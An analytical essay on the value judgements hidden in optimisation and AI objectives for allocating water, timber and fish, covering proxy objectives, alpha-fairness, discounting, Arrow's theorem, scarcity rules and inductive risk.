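Lawyers and economists have dealt for decades with a similar problem, the incomplete contract, which does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) compares such contracts with the objectives that designers give to AI systems. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise the comparison, contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every case is expensive. Objectives have gaps for similar reasons, since designers make errors, some things of value are hard to measure, and engineering time costs money.

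A statute has gaps for all of these reasons and for a political one. Ranchers and hikers could both support a law that lists range and recreation without ranking them. If Congress had ranked one use above the other, one group would have had a reason to oppose the bill. Some of the vagueness in a public mandate is probably necessary to get it passed, so better drafting won't remove it.

People can often work around gaps in a mandate. A judge interpreting a contract can consider what the parties would reasonably have intended. A forest ranger with an unforeseen problem can ask a supervisor, follow professional custom, or hold a meeting and hear objections. An optimiser has only its formula, in which a missing term has the same effect as a weight of zero. Congress could leave the value of trout undecided in 1960, but a program that schedules logging gives them a value even if its programmers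 never considered trout.

### Four versions of the same flood goal

Including a goal in the formula doesn't guarantee a good outcome for that goal, because the modeller also has to choose how to measure it. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tested how much this choice matters on the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Keeping the reservoirs fuller generates more power but leaves less room to catch a flood. Dikes protect the city up to a water level of 13.4 metres, with alarm levels at 6 and 11.25 metres.

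The team wrote four versions of the problem, all with the same three broad goals, and used evolutionary search to find a Pareto set of operating policies for each. It then retested the policies on a hundred times as many simulated river flows.

| Version | How it scored a policy | What happened on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst result in 50 simulations of 20 years each | Good for hydropower, but several policies failed to protect Hanoi from a 100-year flood |
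| Worst 1 per cent | Result at the worst 1 per cent mark of 1,000 single years | Protected Hanoi from a 100-year flood, with less hydropower on average |
| Average | Average of 1,000 single years, but floods scored as in the worst 1 per cent version | More hydropower, but floods were worse than the search had indicated |
| Average and steadiness | As for the average version, plus how much hydropower varied between years | Floods were again worse than indicated, though less so, and the steadiest policies gave up a lot of power |

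Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative policies, and the worst-case version was supposed to be the most cautious about floods. The national flood committee had suggested the formula for damage, which rises very steeply once the water passes 11.25 metres. But the worst-case version averaged the damage over each 20-year simulation, so 19 quiet years could hide one terrible one, and many small floods could produce the same average as a single catastrophe. Its score also depended on the worst of 50 simulations, so it changed a great deal when the team simulated other flows.

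The resulting policies kept the big Hoa Binh reservoir high, which is good for electricity, and relied on the much smaller Thac Ba reservoir to catch floods. In a very wet season, Hoa Binh filled up and had to spill while Thac Ba still had room. The formula therefore favoured hydropower in practice, even though experts had designed it to penalise floods heavily.

The worst-1-per-cent version measured floods in metres instead. It minimised how far the 100-year flood would rise above 11.25 metres and capped that rise at 2.15 metres, where the water would reach the top of the dikes. A separate objective tracked how long the water stayed above 6 metres. The policy that did best on the 100-year flood released water earlier in the monsoon, so the river passed the lower alarm level more often but the higher one less often. Hanoi would accept more weeks of moderately high water, and the strain this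 puts on the dikes, in return for a smaller chance of disaster. Its officials could reasonably want to know about this trade-off before choosing a policy, but the worst-case version barely showed it.

Quinn and colleagues note that if they had used only the worst-case version of the formula, its policies would have seemed acceptable. Consulting the people affected was not enough to prevent the problem, since officials had approved or suggested parts of the formula and nobody could easily have predicted how those parts would interact. The study is limited because it is a simulation and assumes that the climate stays as it was. The team also detected the failure by testing against the 100-year flood, a standard it assumed the public would want. Comparing rival versions is a good way to catch a badly measured goal, but it won't reveal a goal that is missing from all of them.

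### An efficiency measure for California's water

Economic efficiency is an obvious candidate for an objective because it measures many different uses in the same unit, money. California has over 40,000 active water rights, but owners transfer only a few hundred a year, according to *Rethinking Waste* (Cassell 2026). Some of the water could probably do more good elsewhere. *Measuring Water Misallocation in California* (Rafey 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tries to estimate where it is worth most.

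The basic quantity is the marginal product of water, the value an extra unit adds to the crop on a given field. Rafey's draft of October 2025, which he marked preliminary and incomplete, estimates this for every field in the state from 2014 to 2022. It combines satellite data on how much water the crops use with yields, prices and orchard ages. Leaving aside the cost of moving water, an allocation is efficient when an extra unit is worth the same everywhere. If it is worth more on one farm than another, moving some water to the first farm raises the total value of the crops.

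Rafey found large and persistent differences in the value of water. It was worth more south of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, the bottleneck for water moving from north to south. Areas with more senior rights got more value from their water on average, which contradicts the common belief that senior owners waste it. More than 90 per cent of the water that orchards used was "locked in" in any given year, because it would rarely pay a farmer to let productive trees die. Rafey warns against treating all the differences in value as misallocation, since some reflect planting costs that he can't observe. The gap across the Delta is stronger evidence of misallocation, because the prices in the few recorded trades and the amounts farmers will pay to pump groundwater show the same pattern.

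David Sathuluri and Marco Tedesco, researchers at Columbia University, responded in an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. They accept that the system is rigid, but argue that an efficiency analysis mostly captures people who already have water, capital and legal recognition, and leaves out farmworkers, rural communities with contaminated groundwater and tribes with unrecognised claims. They say more than a million Californians lack reliable access to safe drinking water. The advocacy group California Coastkeeper Alliance, in *California's Water System Wasn't Built for You*, estimates 750,000 to 900,000. Sathuluri and Tedesco worry that AI models built to optimise economic efficiency would deepen the existing hierarchy of rights.

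This criticism is a little unfair to Rafey's research, because he set out to value water rights and nobody can value a right that doesn't exist. It applies much better to anyone who would use his measure as an objective function. A household well shares an aquifer with the farms but adds nothing to the value of a crop, so it would be an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. *Externalities of Climate Adaptation in Common-Pool Groundwater Resources* (Hadachek, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) shows that even without an optimiser, California's farmers drill more wells and pump more groundwater in hot and dry years, the water table falls, and more of their neighbours' household wells fail. It also finds that this makes inequality worse.

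The effect of moving water south on those wells is less clear. Farmers who received more river water might pump less, which would help the households around them, while farmers who sold their river water might pump more. An optimiser that counted only crops would not take these effects on households into account.

Economists have good answers to some of this. Ayres, Meng and Plantinga, in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, studied a groundwater market in southern California and found that it brought substantial net benefits. The market may also have raised groundwater levels, which would help anyone with a shallow well. But they measured the benefits through land values, and a farmworker who rents a house may receive little of them. Economics can also account for drinking water. Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang (2026), in *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, estimate what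 clean water is worth to Californians from where they choose to live. They find that weak political accountability diverts investment away from the water systems where it would do the most good, so here an efficiency analysis supports the critics' complaint. But a family's choice of house also depends on what it can afford, so this kind of estimate can understate how much a poor family needs clean water.

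The possible gains from trade are also fairly modest. *Transaction Costs in Water Markets* (Hagerty, 2025) estimates that removing all transaction costs from California's surface water market would produce gains worth 1 to 3 per cent of the state's annual spending on water. Those gains are still worth having, and keeping the present allocation isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever claimed the water first. But gains of this size don't seem to justify leaving household wells out of the formula.

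### Remedies and the limit they share

The simplest remedy is to turn whatever nobody can price into a constraint. Sathuluri and Tedesco point to proposals to prioritise basic human needs and ecosystem flows, and an agency could write these into an optimiser as minimum quantities. But constraints protect only what somebody thought to list, and when water is scarce an optimiser will usually provide only the minimum. Constraints also need meaningful units. Quinn and colleagues could cap the flood level in metres, but they didn't cap the worst-case damage score because nobody could tell what score would be acceptable.

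Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a more general constraint that requires the machine to keep every attribute that the proxy omits at its present level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person. They concede that this is hard for a large and unknown set of attributes. On a river, the constraint would also preserve the damage people had already done, so a lake that a city had half drained would stay half drained.

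The second remedy is periodic revision. The 1960 Act allowed for "periodic adjustments in use", and Teeguarden notes that forest planning regulations later required a revision at least every 15 years. The 1976 act provides for public participation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Timber sales on National Forest System lands*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, revision improves utility if at each review the person puts into the formula the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The proof also requires that the machine waste nothing and change the world little between reviews.

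The second condition would be difficult for a public agency to meet. A program that reallocates water every week could make about 780 allocations between reviews 15 years apart. Public plans also tend to run late. The Forest Service was supposed to complete 123 forest plans by 1985 and had finished 91 by July 1989. Revision works best for harms that people notice quickly and can reverse, such as an unfair campsite quota, but it comes too late for a species that has gone extinct.

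A third approach is to build systems that remain uncertain about the goal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to learn a person's objective from what the person does. An allocation system of this kind might keep several candidate objectives and refer a decision to an official whenever these led to very different shares. That would be safer than confidently maximising the wrong formula. But if the system learned from past allocations, it might infer that California's public wants farmers with senior water rights to get water first.

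All three remedies depend on somebody having a definite set of wishes to protect, update or learn. Economists call this person the principal, and whoever acts for the principal the agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives citizens and their elected officials as one example of a principal and agent. The chain is longer in public allocation, because officials instruct an agency, the agency instructs modellers, and the modellers write the objective. The clearcutting rule disappeared at one of these steps.

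Even a perfect chain would leave a problem at the top, because members of the public want different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person with a single utility function and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Their remedies depend on there being one such person. A rancher and an angler will disagree about which attributes matter most at the next review and how high to set the minimum flow. Learning more about what people want doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in a river basin want the next unit of water to go to the farms and 40 per cent want it left in the river. A system could know this with complete certainty and still have no objective until somebody decided whether the majority should get the whole unit, whether to split it, or whether the river should have had a prior claim.

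## Weighing goals, people and generations against each other

An agency that knows what everybody wants still needs an aggregation rule, a way of combining competing claims into one decision. Examples include majority voting and adding up the value of everybody's crops. Two agencies with the same data and optimiser can allocate water very differently if they use different rules.

### Two districts and 100 units of water

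Suppose an agency has 100 units of water for two farming districts. The first has good soil and grows 3 tonnes of grain with each unit, while the second grows 1 tonne. The agency can get the largest total harvest, 300 tonnes, by giving all the water to the first district. It can get equal harvests by giving 25 units to the first and 75 to the second. Each district then grows 75 tonnes, for a total of 150.

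Alpha-fairness is a family of objective functions that includes both of these answers and a range of compromises. Mo and Walrand defined it for sharing bandwidth on computer networks, according to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018). In the notation of *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), applied to the two harvests u₁ and u₂, the formula is:

score = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α)) ÷ (1 − α)

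The agency chooses α, which can be zero or any positive number. When α is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is log u₁ + log u₂ instead. At the best allocation, moving a little water from one district to the other doesn't change the score, so each district's share is proportional to its productivity raised to the power (1 − α)/α. If α is 2, the power is −½, so the first district's share is proportional to 3^(−½), or about 0.58, and the second's to 1. The first district therefore gets about 37 units and the second about 63.

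| α | Water to first district | Water to second district | First harvest | Second harvest | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 | 110 | 63 | 173 |
| Approaching infinity | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The value of α expresses how much the agency would let a better-off district lose so that a worse-off one can gain a tonne. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives this rate as the ratio of the two harvests, raised to the power α. If the first district harvests three times as much as the second, the agency would accept a loss of 1 tonne when α is 0, 3 tonnes when it is 1, and 9 tonnes when it is 2. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) calls α the "inequality aversion parameter". Better soil surveys would improve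 the agency's estimates of productivity, but they wouldn't show how averse to inequality it should be.

Some theorists have tried to derive a value for α. Setting α to 1 gives the Nash bargaining solution, which follows from a few conditions on how two reasonable parties would settle. But the score in this example assumes that both districts would get nothing if the talks failed. A district with senior water rights would keep its water, so it would have little reason to accept that starting point. The public also disagrees about whether such a district deserves to start with an advantage.

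*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes how analysts usually try several values of α and then check whether the results are satisfactory. This is reasonable if the people checking have the authority to make the choice. A legislator can form an opinion about 37 units against 63 much more easily than about α = 2.

After choosing α, the agency must still decide what to equalise. If it applies the formula to water instead of harvests, every value of α above zero gives each district 50 units. The allocation also depends on whether the agency counts districts or residents. Suppose the first district has 1,000 residents, the second has 4,000, and each divides its harvest equally among its residents. With α at 1, the agency would give each district 50 units if it counted districts, but 20 units to the first and 80 to the second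 if it counted residents.

The same formula can spread a benefit over time. The steady-catch objective in the walleye study, which raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, is alpha-fairness applied across years, with α = 0.4.

### Benefits that arrive in fifty years

Most economic analyses use a discount rate to compare benefits at different dates, so a benefit counts for less the longer people have to wait for it. If the yearly rate is r, a benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as:

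B ÷ (1 + r)^t

A benefit of 100 in 50 years counts as about 23 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent and about 3 at 7 per cent. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended both rates to federal agencies in its 2003 guidance, so either would have looked normal in an official analysis.

The discount rate can determine whether an optimiser schedules logging now or later. Suppose a stand of public timber would sell for 100 today and, because the trees are growing, for 163 in ten years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the later sale is worth 121 today, so the optimiser waits. At 7 per cent, it is worth 83, so the optimiser schedules the logging now.

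An aquifer that refills very slowly presents a similar choice. Leaving a unit of water underground for 50 years is worthwhile only if the water will then be worth more than 4 times what it is worth today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, or more than 29 times at 7 per cent. Discounting can also make permanent damage look small. If overpumping deprived a region of 1 unit of benefit every year, starting in about 50 years and continuing forever, the total loss would be valued today at about 8 units at 3 per cent and less than half a unit at 7 per cent.

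There are good reasons to discount future benefits. First, an agency that invests 23 today at 3 per cent will have 100 in 50 years, so giving up 50 today to produce the same 100 would be a poor way to help people in the future. Second, those people may be richer, and an extra tonne of grain matters less to somebody who already has plenty. Third, with a discount rate of zero, a small benefit that continued forever would outweigh any finite sacrifice, and each generation might have to give up nearly everything for the ones after it.

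The argument about richer descendants depends on the same judgement about inequality as the case of the two districts. In a standard formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, the discount rate is δ + α × g, where g is the yearly growth in people's consumption, α is the aversion to inequality, and δ is an extra discount applied to people only because they live later. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and δ is zero, the rate is 2 per cent with α at 1 and 4 per cent with α at 2. An agency that is more averse to inequality should therefore discount the future more heavily, provided it expects people in the future to be better off.

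But the farmers who inherit an empty aquifer may be worse off. If their consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, the same formula with α at 2 would give a rate of −2 per cent, and benefits to them would count for more than benefits today. The investment argument also holds only if somebody invests the money for them and they can buy back what they have lost, which is impossible if a fish species has gone extinct. As for δ, Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is "ethically indefensible". Many philosophers agree, though some accept a very small δ to allow for the chance that nobody will be left to benefit.

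Discounting seems defensible for ordinary goods that money can replace, but much less so for a resource that can't recover. An agency could protect such a resource with a constraint instead. The legal ceiling on timber sales from national forests, for instance, stays the same when the discount rate rises. Pennsylvania's constitution counts future generations among the owners of its natural resources, and it is hard to see how the state, as their trustee, could justify counting 100 units of benefit to them as only 3.

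The choice is easy to overlook in reinforcement learning, where developers routinely set a discount factor, a number that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. They often choose it to make training stable. If each step is a year, a reward of 100 received in 50 years counts as about 61 with a factor of 0.99 and about 8 with a factor of 0.95.

### Combining people's rankings

Alpha-fairness needs quantities that the agency can compare between people, such as tonnes. Stakeholders can often say only which plan they like best, which second and which least. Suppose a farmers' group, a city and an angling club rank three plans that favour crops, the city and the river:

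| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Crops | City | River |
| City | City | River | Crops |
| Anglers | River | Crops | City |

Two of the three prefer crops to city, two prefer city to river, and two prefer river to crops. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever plan the agency adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. If everybody prefers one plan to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. The collective order of two plans should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences should always prevail. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are three or more options.

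The condition about pairs is the one that rules usually break. Under the Borda count, each person gives 2 points to their first choice of three plans, 1 to the second and none to the third. Suppose three people rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the agency drops C, A beats B by three votes to two. Everybody ranked C below B, yet listing it changed the winner. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some power over the result, even if everyone votes honestly.

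The theorem shows that every voting rule has a defect in some situations, not that collective choice is impossible or that all rules are equally bad. An agency can choose the rule whose defect it minds least. Majority voting avoids the problem when there are only two options. It also does so when the options lie along a single line and each person prefers those nearer to their favourite, as they might if the only question were how much water to leave in a river. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

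An agency can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using measurements that are comparable across districts, since the result applies to rules that use only rankings. An optimiser with an alpha-fair objective can rank any number of plans consistently because it takes into account how much each district would gain or lose. But the agency then has to defend its choice of measure. Tonnes of grain are comparable, for example, though a tonne may be a small part of one family's income and all of another's.

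The theorem also applies to systems that learn what stakeholders want. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes one in which stakeholders build computational models of their own views and the models then vote. Better models would represent each person more faithfully, but the developers would still have to choose a voting rule.

### Who chose the axes

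Analysts can present a Pareto set instead of choosing α or another rule, so that officials make the value judgement. In the grain example, if the two axes are the districts' harvests, the Pareto set contains every allocation that uses all the water, from 100 units for the first district to 100 for the second, so officials still have to settle the whole ethical question.

The analyst still chose the axes. If they are total harvest and equality of harvests, the set runs only from 100 units for the first district down to 25, because giving it less would reduce the total and make the harvests less equal. If the second axis is equality of water instead, the set stops at 50. An official who believes in equal harvests would then never see the 25–75 split, because a 50–50 split is better on both measures.

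One remedy is to try several formulations, as Quinn and colleagues did on the Red River. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies*, recommend repeatedly optimising and visualising different formulations to capture the most important trade-offs between stakeholders. Mohamed, Bierkens and colleagues (2026) formulated one water-planning problem under three principles of justice: Rawlsian, which favours the worst-off; utilitarian, which favours the greatest total benefit; and sufficientarian, which aims for everybody to have enough. They found that the choice of principle can fundamentally shift the trade-offs and change how well a given strategy seems to perform.

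On the Yellow River in China, another factor mattered more than the allocation principle. Attema's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Ethical water allocations based on water footprint caps* (2023), compared six rules for dividing water among 31 sub-basins. Each rule set shares in proportion to land area, population, GDP, the inverse of GDP, irrigation demand or industrial demand. Attema set aside part of the natural flow for the environment, then used an evolutionary search to allocate the remaining water for each month from 2010 to 2014.

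The rules differ widely on paper but gave similar results in the simulation. One large and almost empty sub-basin should get 35 per cent of the water under inverse GDP and 0.06 per cent under GDP, but in the simulation it got 1.8 per cent and 1.6 per cent respectively. Attema's scarcity index, which compares recorded water use with the water available, had a spring average between 62.7 and 63.7 under all six rules.

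Part of the explanation is physical, since water can't flow uphill from the main river into a dry tributary. One tributary sub-basin received 0.4 per cent of the water, although its share by population would have been 16 per cent. If shares had to be exactly proportional to population, the driest tributary's supply would limit how much every other sub-basin could receive. Attema estimates that the river's users might then get only about 10 per cent of the available water.

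To avoid this, Attema gave the search a second objective, to leave as little water unused as possible. The program then picked the option with the lowest combined score on the two objectives, so no official chose from the Pareto set. A lot of the water went to sub-basins far down the main river. One of them, with 11 per cent of the population, received 36 per cent of the water under the population rule. Not wasting water is a reasonable goal, but it overrode much of what the six rules were supposed to achieve.

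The study is weak evidence about the real river. It included only five reservoirs and left the water stored in them out of the calculation of fair shares. Attema concludes that the model is not ready for actual use. A better model might show larger differences between the rules.

One of the rules also uses a poor measure of its principle. Attema uses inverse GDP to represent the principle that the underprivileged should benefit, but the rule uses each sub-basin's total GDP, so it favours sub-basins with few inhabitants. One sub-basin with 0.09 per cent of the population and 0.11 per cent of the GDP would get 19 per cent of the water, even though its people are slightly richer than average. GDP per person would have represented the principle better.

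### Rules that don't maximise a total

In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster studied how public institutions allocate scarce goods. "Local" refers to decisions by particular institutions, such as a draft board or a transplant service, each with its own idea of fairness. Das, a computer scientist, argues that designers of allocation systems should learn from this work because institutions often set priorities that don't match any standard measure of social welfare.

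Some of the principles Das takes from Elster depend on how well off people are, and these can easily conflict. Suppose three farms want a district's one spare turn of irrigation water.

| Farm | Income without the water | Income with the water | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 100 | 10 |

Farm A gets the water if priority goes to the greatest need, B if it goes to the greatest gain, and C if it goes to the best final outcome. A selective school follows the third rule when it admits the pupils who will be strongest at the end, whether or not it improves them much. An optimiser that maximised total income would choose B, and one that gave weight only to the poorest farm would choose A, but no value of α would lead it to choose C.

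An agency may have good reasons to accept a lower total benefit. Das gives the example of organ transplants, where the sickest patients commonly go first even though operating earlier on healthier ones might produce better results overall. People would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, and a drought agency might keep a struggling village supplied for the same reason. But applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need when it earns them priority, and Das cites work on using audits to discourage this. For irrigation, audits could use satellite estimates of crop water use.

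Other principles ignore welfare. A queue allocates by waiting time, and seniority in water rights works the same way, except that nobody ever gives up their place. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and its appeal is mostly procedural. *Integrating equity and justice principles in water resources modeling and management* stresses transparency for procedural justice in water management. Hunters who fail to draw a tag can see that nobody judged them less deserving, and the wildlife agency doesn't have to estimate how much each of them would enjoy the hunt. Lotteries make most sense for things that are hard to divide, such as a tag or a campsite. With water, an agency can usually give everyone a smaller share instead.

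The agency can combine a guaranteed minimum with any of these rules. If each grain district must get at least 30 units and the agency then maximises the total harvest, the districts get 70 and 30 units and the harvest is 240 tonnes. That is close to the result with α at 0.5, but the two rules give different results in a drought. With only 60 units, the minimum would give the districts 30 each, while alpha-fairness would still give the first district three times as much as the second.

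Software can carry out all of these rules. Unlike a weighted objective, they don't let one person's gain override another person's claim, however large the gain. But they have a weakness when a society uses many of them at once. Das notes that decisions that are each fair locally can together seriously harm one group. A newly arrived community might lose water because it has no senior rights and lose fishing quota because it has no past catch, and neither agency would be responsible for the combined harm.

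### Ranking and sharing in a shortage

A ranking that looks mild when a resource is plentiful can become severe when it is scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses this mathematically by comparing hierarchical prioritisation, which serves the top category completely before moving to the next, with weighted prioritisation, which gives every category a fixed share of the budget. In the model, each person receives one unit or nothing, and everyone within a category has the same chance of receiving a unit.

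Moon and Guha illustrated the difference with data on people in homeless shelters in a large North American city. The hierarchical rule gave housing to families before single adults, while the weighted rule gave families 70 per cent of the housing. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families, so both rules favoured them, although neither took refugee status into account. With enough housing for 5 per cent of the people, the hierarchical rule gave refugees a 5.5 per cent chance of housing and everyone else a 4.4 per cent chance. Moon and Guha put the refugees' relative advantage at 26 per cent under this rule and 13 per cent under the weighted rule.

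The gap between 5.5 and 4.4 per cent is about one percentage point, so an official may consider it negligible. Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for housing may care more about the ratio, which can become very large when a group's chances are close to zero. This is plausible, though a mathematical model can't establish what people feel. An agency should probably look at both the gap and the ratio, since a large ratio between two tiny chances may reflect a difference that affects very few people.

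Seniority in water rights has the same structure as their model, though the model isn't about natural resources. Suppose two districts each have a right to 60 units of water and one right is older. When the river supplies 100 units, the senior district gets 60 and the junior 40. When it supplies 70, the senior district still gets 60 and the junior only 10, so the ratio of their shares rises from 1.5 to 6. With equal weights, they would get 50 each in the first case and 35 each in the second.

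Sharing the shortage equally isn't always better, because a partial share of water may bring no benefit. If two orchards each need 40 units to survive and only 70 are available, giving each 35 could kill both, while ranking them would save one. Under seniority, farmers also know in advance who will go short, so those with junior rights can plant crops they can afford to abandon. Moon and Guha don't reject ranking either, and they acknowledge that a lottery or queue may be unacceptable when some people's needs are much more acute.

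A drought plan could therefore rank some uses and share the remaining water among the rest. It might supply households first, then keep orchards alive, and then cut water for all other farming by the same percentage. Each step takes absolute priority over the next, so if household supply includes water for lawns, households could keep watering them while orchards die.

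## Value judgements hidden in models and data

If every house has a single meter, a drought plan that supplies households first will give watering lawns the same priority as drinking water, because the meter data doesn't separate the two uses. That priority results from how the water company installed its meters, not from a council vote.

This is a hidden value judgement, a choice about what or who matters that people present as technical or mistake for a technical one. An agency can debate its objectives and weights in public for months and still miss such choices, because they are in the model and its data rather than in the objective function.

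### Baselines and map units

A baseline is the starting point from which a model measures change. Suppose a district has to cut its water use by 20 per cent. Ten years ago, two farms used 100 units each. One still does, while the other has installed drip irrigation and now uses 70. If the software calculates the cut from last year's use, the farms get 80 and 56 units, and the farm that saved water early gets less. If it calculates the cut from use ten years ago, each farm may have 80 units and the farm with drip irrigation needn't cut at all, though the district then saves only 12 per cent of what it uses now. A programmer might choose last year's figures simply because the records are better.

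Nature has no obvious baseline either. The planning regulations for US national forests required plant and animal diversity to be at least as great as in a "natural forest", and Teeguarden points out that a wide range of forest conditions could count as natural. A forest that burns every twenty years and one that has not burned for three centuries can both be natural, but they shelter different species. An ecologist who picks one as the reference for a model also chooses which species the plan will favour.

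Modellers also divide the land into cells and treat everything inside a cell as the same. Suppose groundwater falls by 5 metres under one village and stays level under four others of the same size. A model with a cell for each village shows that one village's wells are at risk, while a model with one cell for all five shows an average fall of 1 metre, which seems harmless. Modellers often use larger cells to save computing time or because nobody has finer data.

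The choice of unit can also determine whether people accept a model. Four states in southern India dispute the water of the Cauvery River. A project with Dutch government funding applied Water Accounting Plus, a framework for estimating how much water a basin has and how people use it. The funders hoped that a neutral analysis would encourage cooperation, but the states did not accept it. In *Of models and men* (2025), ter Horst, who worked on the project, lists several mismatches between the model and the existing way of managing the river. The model treated the whole basin as its unit and used pixels, whereas the authorities managed the river by reservoir and used separate monitoring points. The model also had a built-in goal, "more crop per drop". A basin-wide account makes it natural to ask how the whole basin could produce more, but states quarrelling over their shares may care more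 about how much water each reservoir releases.

### Laws, futures and gaps in the data

Every model treats some things as fixed. The code uses the same kind of constraint for a physical fact, such as water not flowing uphill, and for a rule that an agency can change, such as the highest permitted level of a reservoir. For large dams on the Sacramento River in California, the US Army Corps of Engineers sets a maximum level for each month, known as the rule curve. *How Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making Is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation* (Ziaja, 2022) reports that most federal rule curves date from the mid-twentieth century and rest on a limited sample of past weather. A modeller who enters the curve as a fixed limit is following the law, but nobody will learn the effects of keeping the old rule unless somebody also runs the model with a different curve.

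Sometimes the fixed assumption is the point in dispute. An electricity company in the Pacific Northwest regularly argued that, according to its model, it couldn't close its old coal plants without making the power supply unreliable. But it had set up the model to exclude any grid without those plants. After the company changed that setting, the results suggested that it could close plants and keep the supply reliable. This account is second-hand. Ziaja heard it from a staff member at California's utilities commission and doesn't name the company. It is plausible, though, because an optimiser can't select an option that its inputs exclude.

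Modellers also choose which futures to simulate. If they leave out the worst droughts, the people who lose their water first in a drought will look safer than they are. The New Zealand conservation study had a similar problem, because its single mild climate scenario lacked the harsh conditions needed to train a cautious policy. Modellers must also decide which futures count as bad, for example by setting the lowest acceptable level for Lake Powell on the Colorado River.

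Data exist where somebody had a reason to collect them. Satellite images show orchards and cities meter their customers, but often nobody records the water level in a household well. The model then omits the well, or an analyst fills the gap with an average or a zero. When a factory reports no figure for a pollutant, for example, a zero is correct if the factory doesn't discharge it but badly wrong if the factory failed to report it.

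### How much evidence is enough

An agency rarely knows for certain that a fish stock is about to collapse, so it needs to decide how much evidence should trigger a closure. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this kind of decision brings values into science itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
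2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Rudner observed that we want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If the evidence scientists should require depends on how serious a mistake would be, they make value judgements in their role as scientists. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

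The fishery shows how much can depend on the fourth step. Let p be the probability that the stock will collapse if fishing continues. Suppose that missing a collapse is nine times as bad as closing the fishery needlessly, and give a needless closure a cost of 1. Staying open then has an expected cost of 9 × p, and closing has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Closing is better when:

9p > 1 − p

Closing a fishery is better than keeping it open when the estimated chance of collapse, p, is above 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is how many times worse a missed collapse is than an unnecessary closure. This threshold is 10 per cent if a missed collapse is nine times worse, and 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad. If p is 20 per cent, a manager who sets k at 9 will close the fishery and a manager who sets k at 1 will keep it open, even though they agree on the chance of collapse.

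The costs here measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. A closure costs the fleet its income even when it saves the stock. So if that income is worth 1, missing a collapse is nine times as bad as a needless closure only if the collapse costs 10 in total.

Instead of writing down a value for k, an agency may use a standard statistical test. It then concludes that a stock has declined only if a stable stock would produce such low survey results less than 5 per cent of the time. This rule limits false alarms but not missed declines. Under the same rule, a thorough survey might miss 10 per cent of serious declines and a cheap one 70 per cent. Spending less on surveys can therefore allow boats to keep fishing a declining stock for longer.

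Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists read the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin differently. A fishery analyst may similarly have to decide whether one enormous survey catch was a fluke, how to read a blurred growth ring in a fish's ear bone, and what share of the fish die naturally each year. An error in any of these could lead to overfishing or a needless closure. Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. Wanting the boats to keep working is no reason to believe fish are plentiful, but the harm a mistake would cause can be a reason to demand more evidence before saying they are.

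### Leaving the threshold to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act, partly because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. A fish stock estimate might go both to the regulator that sets the quota and to a bank that lends money for boats, and no single standard of proof would suit both.

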